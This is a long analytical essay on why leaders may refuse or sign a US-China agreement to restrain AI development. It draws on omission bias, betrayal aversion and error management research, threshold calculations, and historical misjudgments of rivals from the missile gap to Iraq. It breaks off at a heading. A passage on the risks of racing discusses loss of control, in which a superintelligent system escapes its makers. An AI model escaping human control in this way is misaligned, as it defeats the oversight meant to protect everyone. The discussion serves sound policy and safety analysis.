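People judge harm more harshly when someone causes it by acting than when someone allows it, even if the harm is equal. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that people thought it worse to risk a child's death from a vaccine's side effects than to risk it from the flu by not vaccinating, even when the flu risk was as large or larger.

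This arguably applies to AI because a race is already under way. Signing an agreement is a new act, and any harm from cheating follows from it, whereas a leader who does not sign seems only to let the race continue.

A 1991 study by Spranca, Minsk and Baron is the classic demonstration of omission bias outside medicine. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated one of its experiments with 313 American adults recruited online. In one story, a club tennis player called John is due to face a famous professional in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which his opponent is allergic. In some versions John recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while his opponent orders it. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect a neighbour who caused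 it. She harms the innocent driver either by lying to the police or by failing to act.

In the original study, each participant judged every version, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them. Jamison and colleagues showed each participant only one version of each story. People who read that the character had acted rated the harm as more immoral than people who read that the character had failed to act, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the character more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53. With a gap of 0.45, if one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read about an act will give the harsher rating about 62% of the time. Participants also saw acts as more intentional and more clearly the cause of the harm.

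The wider literature shows an effect of about the same size, but with much less certainty. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. There was some sign that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect survived most corrections for this.

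The comparison with a leader is weaker because the characters in both stories want to hurt someone, whereas a leader who signs an agreement and is cheated meant no harm. A leader's responsibility may also weaken the comparison. An early version of the meta-analysis, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, raised the possibility that the effect is weaker when the person has a high degree of responsibility for the victim. The 2022 version found some evidence that responsibility makes a difference, but there were too few studies to be sure. A president is responsible for the country's safety, so having done nothing is a poor defence against blame.

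The last difficulty is that much of racing consists of actions, such as restricting chip exports, speeding up permits for data centres or buying AI for the armed forces. Omission bias protects a leader who orders a speed-up from blame much less than one who declines to sign an agreement.

### The shame of being duped

People will pay more to avoid being betrayed than to avoid losing the same money by bad luck. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) showed this in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, in an experiment with 145 students in the Boston area. Each decision-maker could take a sure $10 or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. The researchers asked for the lowest probability of getting $15 at which the person would take the gamble, which they called the minimum acceptable probability.

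The experiment had three versions. In the first, the decision-maker played alone, and chance settled the gamble. In the second, chance still settled it, but a passive partner also received $15 if the decision-maker got $15, or $22 if the decision-maker got $8. In the third, the payments were the same, but the partner chose whether to share fairly, so that both got $15, or betray the decision-maker and take the $22.

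| Who settles the gamble | Average minimum probability of the good outcome |
|---|---|
| Chance, with no partner | 37% |
| Chance, with a passive partner | 32% |
| The partner | 54% |

The money was the same throughout, and so were the partner's gains in the last two versions. People nevertheless accepted up to a 68% risk of the bad outcome when it came from chance, but only a 46% risk when it came from a partner's betrayal.

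These answers imply a dollar value for people's dislike of betrayal. If people value money in proportion to its amount and the whole difference is due to betrayal, an average answer of 32% means that they treated the $8 from chance as worth about $7.65, and an answer of 54% means that they treated the $8 from a partner who betrayed them as worth about $4.13. They therefore disliked being cheated about $3.50 more than being unlucky, although both outcomes paid only $2 less than the sure payment.

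In the third version, nine of the 31 partners chose to share. Decision-makers who had asked for better odds than that took the sure $10. Under the procedure, the researchers told them how many partners in the room were trustworthy, but not what their own partner had chosen. Even in a laboratory, they did not find out whether refusing to trust that person had been a mistake.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered other explanations that their experiment could not rule out. People might dislike giving up control or depending on someone's kindness, or they might worry about misjudging a stranger. Bohnet and Zeckhauser still favoured aversion to betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who accepted a high wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

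The pattern also appears outside the United States. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person rather than on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the difference at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil. The finding covers the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, but it concerns ordinary people rather than leaders.

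*Feeling Duped* (Vohs, Baumeister and Chin, 2007) offers an explanation of why betrayal hurts so much. It introduced the word "sugrophobia" for the fear of being a sucker. People with a strong fear of being duped are watchful and sceptical about any possible deal, while people with little of it may not notice when someone has cheated them. Being duped also makes people go over what they should have done differently, which can teach them a useful lesson but can also deepen the fear. Kathleen Vohs, a social psychologist, told Popular Science that people who feel duped see "an element of themselves in what occurred". Someone who signed a bad contract blames themselves as well as the person who cheated them, whereas a burglary victim can just blame the burglar.

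*Feeling Duped* presents a theory that draws on earlier research, and does not test it with a new experiment. Vohs (2007) described it as a theory in her introduction to the same journal issue. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who studies the moral psychology of contracts, reached a similar view from experimental work. She wrote in Time's *Why We Hate Being Scammed* that people will go far out of their way to avoid feeling cheated.

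All of this concerns the person who takes the risk. It may explain why a leader would dread being cheated by a rival, but it does not directly explain why the public would blame the leader more. For that, voters would have to share the humiliation or see it as a sign of incompetence. Both seem plausible, since an adversary that cheats a president has in a sense cheated the country, and being outwitted reflects badly on someone whose job is to negotiate. A needless race does not humiliate the leader in this way, and voters may even admire the leader for standing firm.

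### How much of this is inference

None of these studies asked the public to compare a leader who was cheated by a rival with one who raced needlessly and did the same amount of harm. Bohnet and Zeckhauser measured how students gamble with a few dollars. Jamison and colleagues measured what people think of a man who spoils a tennis player's dinner. Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts worked out what rational voters and leaders would do under stated assumptions. The claim that a is larger than b for an AI agreement is an inference from these studies, none of which estimates either share.

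The inference is stronger for some mechanisms than for others. A broken agreement is easier to see than one that was never reached, almost by definition, and no particular psychology is needed to explain this. The experiments on betrayal are careful and cover several countries, but they study only the decision-maker's feelings. Omission bias is a real effect of moderate size, but racing only partly fits the definition of an omission.

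A direct test would be inexpensive. Each participant would read about either a president who signed an AI agreement and was cheated, or one who refused an agreement that the rival would have kept. The stated harm to the country would be the same, and participants would say how much they blamed the president. However, the second group has to be told that the rival would have complied, which real voters almost never learn. Researchers could therefore add a third group that reads only that the president refused and a race followed. The difference between the second and third groups would show how much knowing that the rival would have complied affects blame. Any remaining gap between the first and second groups would come from shame, omission bias or something else.

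### When haste draws the blame

The asymmetry could reverse. Suppose an American company rushes out a system that causes a disaster at home, and investigators find that it had skipped safety tests to stay ahead of a Chinese rival. People would then know who caused the harm and when. If the president had also turned down a public offer from Beijing to require such tests in both countries, many voters would conclude that the president had been duped into racing by letting the companies frighten the government.

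A similar reversal could happen without a disaster if an agreement already existed. Leaving it would be an act and staying would be the default, so omission bias, like loss aversion, would favour restraint. A leader who withdrew would also have signed the decision, and would be easy to blame if the rival had been complying all along.

If the shares were reversed, with a at 0.3 and b at 0.9, the leader's threshold would rise to about 67%. The leader would then sign even with some rivals that were more likely to cheat than comply, and signing would leave the country worse off whenever q was between 40% and 67%. Fear of blame pushes leaders away from whichever mistake the public finds easier to see and harder to forgive, so it doesn't always make them tougher.

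Only some disasters would have this effect. If nobody could trace the disaster to haste, or if the government could blame a foreign attack, voters might well demand more speed. The disaster would also have to happen while the leader was still in office or still cared about the party's reputation.

Blame also has an upper limit. A leader can lose an election and a reputation, but a catastrophe that killed a large part of the population would lose the leader no more votes than a bad recession might. If the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is right, most of R is a loss of this kind. A leader can bear only a smaller share of a larger loss, so b falls as R grows.

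## Is leaning toward suspicion a bias or a sensible response to the stakes?

Fear of blame distorts AI policy only if it pushes the leader's threshold below the one that serves the country. The threshold that served the country was 40% in the draft agreement, but that figure rested on illustrative pay-offs. If a rival could cheat and use advanced AI to dominate the country permanently, C would be many times larger than R, and a leader would be right to refuse to sign at a 15% risk of cheating.

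### Why some alarms should go off too often

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, compare human judgment to a fire alarm. Missing a fire does far more harm than a false alarm, so engineers make alarms oversensitive, which leads to more mistakes in total but less harm. Haselton and Buss argue that evolution shaped human judgment in the same way wherever one error was repeatedly worse for our ancestors than its opposite. For example, people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes but rarely mistake snakes for sticks (Johnson et al., 2013).

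Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship, and one of their predictions resembles the problem of trusting a treaty partner. An ancestral woman who believed a man's false promises risked raising a child alone, while one who doubted a sincere man mostly received more proof of his sincerity. The theory therefore predicts that women will doubt men's commitment too much. When 217 undergraduates rated how far men avoid commitment on a scale from one to seven, women's ratings averaged 4.52 and men's 3.96. The gap fits the prediction, though men's opinions of other men are an imperfect measure of the truth.

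McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, calculated how weak a belief can be and still justify caution. Let z be the harm from the worse error divided by the harm from the milder one. Someone who always picks the option with the better expected result should guard against the worse error whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + z). Setting z to C/R gives the threshold rule. The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful, 25% when being cheated is three times as harmful as racing needlessly, and 10% when it is nine times as harmful. The threshold falls fastest at first, so even a moderate difference in harm justifies a good deal of suspicion.

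Their example is George Clooney, who loses little from a slap in the face and a lot from a missed romance. Suppose he approaches any woman he thinks has at least a 1% chance of being interested, and that 2% of women are. He will approach every woman he meets and be slapped 98% of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate. By the same reasoning, a leader for whom being cheated is 99 times worse than racing needlessly will race whenever he thinks the chance of being cheated is at least 1%.

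### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that because no world government enforces agreements, a policy that benefits everyone if all cooperate can bring disaster if others do not. In his account, cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others brings little gain, mutual cooperation is much better than mutual hostility, and each side expects the other to cooperate. In the threshold rule, these conditions correspond to a small C, a large R and a low q.

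Jervis added two conditions that depend on technology and geography. States can relax more when defending is easier than attacking, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI might meet neither condition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that leaves the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. It adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise.

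The strongest claim for a large C is that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let it take control over all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this case before attacking it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. The argument has four assumptions:

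- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever alone controls it gains a decisive advantage.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
- Some other country is racing or will race.

The second assumption rests on the idea that AGI could do most human work, including AI research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays reportedly influenced officials in Washington, wrote that the free world's "very survival" would be at stake.

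If this is right, the invented pay-offs need changing. Suppose that being cheated leaves the country at −310 points instead of −10, because the rival's dominance is permanent. C is then 50 − (−310), or 360, R is still 40, and the threshold is 10%. The leader should race unless at least 90% sure that the rival won't cheat.

But each step in the argument for a decisive lead is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead brief. In Lindsay's interview, Graylin argued that a very intelligent system would still need time to run real experiments before it could discover anything new. He also doubted that either country would use such a system to shut down the other's power grid, because both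 know how the attack would escalate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that losing the race would be far less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage, since the losers could catch up. A leader cannot know in advance whether the winner will gain such an advantage, and even a low probability of permanent subordination may make C large. If the pay-off from being cheated is −310 with a probability of 20% and −10 otherwise, the average is −70, which makes C 120 and the threshold 25%.

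### What a needless race could cost

Haselton and Buss's alarm is worth having because a false alarm does little harm. Johnson et al. likewise call it harmless to mistake a stick for a snake, whereas a needless AI race might do harm. The sincere suitor answers suspicion by offering more proof, but a sincere rival might start racing instead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it extremely dangerous. They grant that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded. A government could avoid this risk in only three ways:

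- Its rivals might not have noticed what was at stake. But then they would not be racing, and there would be no reason to hurry.
- It might keep the project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, since rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. That would mean a very close contest with no time to spare for safety.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a war would follow. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless activity. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

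Loss of control means people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a decisive lead should worry about it more, because a system able to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped them. They do not estimate how likely loss of control is. A decisive lead also requires AI to improve very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and sudden progress leaves the least time to develop controls. Winning would bring a further danger, because the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's democracy.

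Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite the risk of losing control. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either lost control or Chinese dominance. If losing control and Chinese dominance are equally bad, racing is the better choice.

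The result changes if losing control is much worse than being dominated. Suppose China would also run a 10% risk of losing control. Holding back then carries an 18% chance of Chinese dominance and a 2% chance of losing control, while racing carries a 10% chance of losing control. Holding back is better if losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as being dominated. The example also assumes the United States cannot affect what China does. An agreement that cut the combined 20% risk from holding back to below 10% would make holding back the better choice even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

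The draft agreement's payoffs can also include catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% in an open race, 2% if both countries keep the agreement, and 8% if the rival cheats by racing alone in secret. The table shows the chance of cheating above which racing is the better choice.

| Pay-off if the rival cheats | Catastrophe left out | Catastrophe costs 500 points | Catastrophe costs 2,000 points |
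|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (the country can recover) | 40% | 62% | 91% |
| −310 (permanent subordination) | 10% | 19% | 38% |

A catastrophe that costs 2,000 points is five times as bad as falling from mutual restraint to subordination. Counting it raises the threshold from 10% to 38%, close to the original 40%. Catastrophe increases R more than C because an open race is dangerous whoever wins. The result also depends on the 8% chance of catastrophe from a secret project. If that chance were 12%, making a secret project more dangerous than an open race, the threshold would fall to 33%. These probabilities are assumptions, chosen to show how the threshold moves.

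*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and identifies four situations that two rivals might face. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If each fears the other's lead more than catastrophe, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but stop only if they trust each other. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive to both, since neither can count on winning.

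Those who favour keeping the lead have arguments for a lower R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that safety researchers learn most from the most capable systems and can use them as assistants, so slower development would also slow safety work. Faster development would also bring medical and economic benefits sooner. These arguments suggest that a needless race would be less harmful, but they do not show that it would be harmless. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race moves money and people away from research on control.

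The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, objects for a different reason. It warned that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, citing the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but it has little bearing on an agreement that binds both countries, except as a sign that q may be high.

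AI developers' statements on pace follow a similar pattern. In Lindsay's interview, Graylin said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say they would like to slow down but that China would not. By his account, they accept that a slower pace would be safer. They therefore disagree with him about q, since he thinks China's regulators already restrain its developers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, instead called in August 2026 for actions that speed up American innovation and slow rivals, according to Rendall and colleagues.

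Katzke and Futerman disagree with the advocates of racing about how governments rank the possible outcomes. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing, the best outcome is to race while the other side holds back. A government with that ranking would want to break an agreement even if it knew its rival would keep it, and should expect the rival to want the same. Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint above racing alone, because of the risks of war and lost control. Under their ranking, a rival cheats only if it expects the other side to cheat. So whoever is right about the danger of racing is probably also right about how likely a rival is to cheat.

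### Three reasons for the same refusal

A leader who refuses to sign may overestimate the chance of cheating, may estimate it correctly but set a low threshold because C is large, or may be protecting their own career. Overestimating the chance and protecting a career are faults, because they lead to choices that the evidence and the country's interests do not support. A low threshold is not a fault if it rests on an honest estimate of both losses. A leader who counts subordination in C but leaves lost control out of R has also made a mistake, though not about the rival.

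McKay and Efferson distinguish a behavioural bias, a tendency to make one kind of error more often, from a cognitive bias, a systematic departure from what the evidence supports. They showed mathematically that a person can come to avoid the worse error through infinitely many combinations of changes in their beliefs, so the behaviour alone reveals very little about the beliefs behind it.

Some researchers think that even false beliefs can be useful. In *Strategic Instincts*, Johnson argues that overconfidence, the fundamental attribution error and bias toward one's own group can help states succeed when information is poor, although they can also do harm. Ethical Systems' *Can Geopolitical Decision-Making Benefit from a Little Bias?* describes his example of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, who might have resisted Hitler sooner if he had been more prone to the attribution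 error. But an accurate judgment of Hitler would have led to the same policy, without a bias that could cause trouble with a less dangerous rival.

McKay and Efferson explain that error management theory requires false beliefs when the mind cannot both hold accurate beliefs and act cautiously on them. That may be true of someone startled by a stick, but a government can assign one group to estimate q and another to decide what risk to accept.

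When people mix estimating the risk of cheating with deciding how much risk to accept, they can count the same fear twice. Suppose the true chance of cheating is 20% and the threshold for refusing to sign an agreement is 40%. To be careful, intelligence analysts report 30% and the president's advisers lower the threshold to 25%. Either adjustment alone would still lead the president to sign. Together they lead to a race, although nobody meant to be more than moderately cautious.

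### Telling caution from bias

Four tests could separate these explanations.

| Test | Mistaken belief about q | Cautious threshold | Private stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are forecasts of the rival's behaviour accurate on average? | No | Yes | Yes, in private |
| Does caution ease when an agreement risks less? | Yes, but from too high a level | Yes | Only if the risk of blame also falls |
| Does the leader's position change when nobody can assign blame? | No | No | Yes |
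| Does equally strong evidence of good and bad faith move beliefs equally? | Often not | Yes | Yes, in private |

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If an adviser says 30% when the truth is 20%, it takes about 64 forecasts with known outcomes for the gap to be twice its standard error. An unsigned agreement has no outcome to check, so the forecasts would have to cover other things, such as whether Beijing will publish a safety rule or a Chinese company will release a certain model by a given date. Historians have compared past intelligence estimates of rivals with what the rivals turned out to have. No one appears to have published a similar comparison for leaders' forecasts about Chinese AI.

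Haselton and Buss tested whether a bias disappears when the stakes change. Their theory says that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missing a chance once hurt them more than being rejected. It predicts no overestimate for a man's own sister, and their second study, with 289 participants, found none. Similarly, a leader who is merely cautious about AI should accept a hotline for warnings about incidents, where cheating would do little harm, even while refusing a pause. The agreement between Washington and Beijing on such a channel fits sensible caution, but it also fits a fear of blame, because few voters would punish a president for a hotline.

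To test for a private stake, researchers could ask officials to judge the same draft agreement twice, once for publication and once in confidence. They could also compare leaders' views before and after they leave office, although former leaders have less secret information, which may also change their views. There seems to be no such study of leaders deciding about AI.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance, q, that the rival will cheat, which is odds of two to three. The rival then admits inspectors, which it would be twice as likely to do if it were honest, so the odds should halve and q should fall to 25%. Later the inspectors find an undeclared data centre, which is twice as likely if the rival is cheating, so the odds should double and q should return to 40%. A leader who gives bad news its full weight but good news only half would divide the odds by about 1.4 after the good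 news, instead of 2. For that leader, q is 49% after the same two events and 79% after five such pairs, even though the good and bad evidence cancels out each time.

Psychologists have found this lopsided judgment in political activists judging their enemies. They have not shown it in leaders judging AI, where people first have to agree on how much each piece of evidence should count. Graylin told Lindsay that China had turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thought were about twice as good as Huawei's. He took this as a sign that China is not racing to AGI, since a government in a hurry would have bought them. A hawk could reply that China was giving up a few months to stop depending on American suppliers, which would help it in a longer race. Graylin himself said the motive was technological independence. If China would be about equally likely to refuse the chips whether or not it means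 to cheat, the refusal should barely change either side's estimate of q.

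## Have governments overrated or underrated their rivals, and who was blamed?

Historians can check some past judgments about rivals because archives have opened or inspectors have gone in. Most of these judgments were about how many weapons a rival had, and only some were about whether it meant to attack or cheat. In AI, overrating Chinese laboratories raises C, the cost of being cheated, and overrating Beijing's hostility raises q, the chance of being cheated.

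### Bombers and missiles that did not exist

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet Union apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, and Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for planes under repair, they concluded that there might be 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. American analysts later projected a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Garthoff worked on such estimates himself and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, so he knows the material well but is not neutral.

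The alarm faded as evidence improved. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The White House used the photographs to refuse the Air Force extra B-52 bombers. *Metz, France* reports that the public dispute continued because the White House kept the source of the photographs secret. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* counted 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 of the larger Bears in service. The agencies had forecast about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957.

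In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In their joint National Intelligence Estimates, American intelligence agencies at first forecast far too many Soviet ICBM launchers and then far too few.

| Estimate made | Forecast for | Estimated launchers | Actual launchers |
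|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1964 | up to 400 | about 209 |
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

These figures are Garthoff's, apart from the range of 140 to 200, which appears in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. He attributes the early errors to poor evidence and a habit of assuming the worst. Estimators thought that underrating the threat could bring defeat, while overrating it would bring only "over insurance". They therefore built caution into the forecast before any president had decided how cautious to be. They also rarely considered that the Soviet Union might be reacting to American weapons.

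Air Force intelligence gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower and more accurate ones. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by exaggerating the size of his missile programme. CIA (1975) describes an "information gap" that spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed in late 1961. In September of that year, Air Force intelligence still thought the Soviet Union had probably had about 50 launchers in mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

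President Dwight Eisenhower played down Sputnik and his popularity plummeted, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and beat Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon, by less than 0.2% of the popular vote. In an election that close, the issue may have decided the result, though nobody can show that it did. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the new administration by telling reporters that there was no gap, but he kept his job. No official seems to have lost a post for overstating the Soviet force. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it.

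### The error changes direction

By the mid-1960s, US forecasts of Soviet forces were too low. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) compared 51 forecasts that defence secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972, to refute the common belief that the United States always exaggerated Soviet forces and so raced against itself. The middle of the forecast range was above the true figure in only two cases, and the top of the range reached it in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle forecast averaged 67% of the actual number. This figure understates the error, because analysts could already see many of the launchers under construction. The number added after each forecast averaged three times the predicted number.

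Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States had built far more than that. Wohlstetter also thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had encouraged analysts to swing from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. The 51 forecasts he examined concern one adversary in one decade and repeat the same assumption year after year, so they are not independent tests. They still refute the claim that American officials always overrated the Soviet Union.

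In a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter questioned whether overrating a rival leads to racing. McNamara decided against a large missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. A leader who believes a Chinese laboratory will catch up whatever Washington does might likewise see less point in racing.

Nobody faced serious consequences for these underestimates at the time; McNamara left the Pentagon in 1968 because of Vietnam. But the low forecasts made the later Soviet build-up more alarming, and by the mid-1970s hawks on the president's board of outside intelligence advisers were complaining that the CIA was complacent. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a group of outside critics called Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, use the same secret data to write a rival assessment. Its mandate,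 reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates held, and nobody appointed a team to argue that they were less ambitious.

Team B forecast perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was 235, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). It also overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet way of detecting submarines, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, so no finding could have reassured it.

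The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* concluded that some of the criticisms were valid, especially the technical ones, but that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. Garthoff, using later evidence, found that nearly all of the criticisms were wrong. The CIA's own forecasts also moved toward the critics' view, though mostly for other reasons. Soviet missile tests had gone better than expected, so from 1977 to 1980 the agency overstated the missiles' accuracy. This fed fears of a "window of vulnerability" in which a surprise attack could destroy American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) concludes that no such window existed.

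Pipes joined the staff of Ronald Reagan's National Security Council. American officials had claimed that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5% a year. When CIA analysts cut the figure to about 2%, Reagan's spokesmen stopped mentioning it. Again, those who had overrated the rival faced no visible consequences.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Leaders did suffer politically for overrating the threat from Iraq. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear claim. United Nations inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles in several hundred inspections. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. In October 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the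 invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and essentially destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

This was a war rather than an arms race, but it resembles misplaced suspicion because Iraq had given up the weapons without convincing anyone. According to the Survey Group, this was partly because Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have them. He had also hoped to resume some of his programmes later, so Washington judged his intentions more accurately than it judged what weapons he had.

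The estimate was partly a reaction to an earlier mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American analysts had believed, and the analysts did not want to underestimate it again.

Official inquiries criticized the intelligence more harshly than the politicians. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the main judgments in the prewar intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons were overstated or unsupported. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about those weapons, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers had used them. Lord Butler's British review in 2004 blamed no individual. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry did not conclude until 2016 that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty.

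The inquiries condemned the estimate before voters punished the leaders. George Tenet, the CIA director, left in mid-2004, and President George W. Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. Bush won re-election in November 2004, four weeks after the Survey Group reported. By then about 1,100 American troops had died. Karol and Miguel (2007), in *The Electoral Cost of War*, estimated that American casualties reduced his share of the national vote by nearly two percentage points. Blair won again in 2005, but his majority in Parliament fell from 167 to 66. In November 2006, with about 2,800 American troops dead, the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, and Donald Rumsfeld resigned as defence secretary the next day. In 2008 Barack Obama attacked Hillary Clinton for having voted for the war when they competed for the Democratic nomination.

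Leaders therefore did suffer politically, but the damage followed the deaths more closely than it followed the news that the weapons did not exist. If the occupation had been short, with few deaths, the false estimate alone might have done Bush little harm.

The invasion of Iraq also produced the evidence that it was needless, because American troops controlled the country and could search it. The chance that voters learn a contest was needless, n in the model of voters' burden of proof, was therefore close to 1. Racing China on AI would give Washington no such access to Chinese data centres.

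The penalty also changed later behaviour. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, the British Parliament refused to support air strikes on Syria, although this time the intelligence that chemical weapons had been used was right. Prime Minister David Cameron acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

### Israel before October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and caught its army badly unprepared. The war killed 2,656 Israelis. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would attack only if it had the air power to take on Israel's air force, and that Syria would attack only if Egypt did. Investigators called this assumption the "concept". Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* reports that a lieutenant, Benjamin Siman Yov, gave his superior documents on Egypt's preparations for war on 1 and 3 October, but military intelligence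 still saw no imminent threat.

The government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. In April 1974 it recommended dismissing the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, the intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, and several other officers. JTA's *Agranat Recommendations Released* reported that the commission cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, because he had acted on what Elazar and Zeira told him. The commission praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for calling up all the reserves when Dayan had recommended only some. It left the ministers' responsibility to parliament and the voters, as *Agranat Commission, on Arab-Israel War (1973)* explains.

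Many Israelis saw Elazar as a scapegoat, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* reports that Zeira accepted some responsibility but wrote that the politicians bore at least as much. Meir's party had won an election in December 1973, although it lost seats. She nevertheless resigned a week after the commission reported, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The army later created a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments.

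Israel, however, had thought Egypt too weak to attack, which is closer to overconfidence than to misplaced trust. The case shows how severely a public can treat leaders surprised by an enemy, but Meir was not a dove who had believed Egypt's promises.

### A treaty the Soviet Union broke in secret

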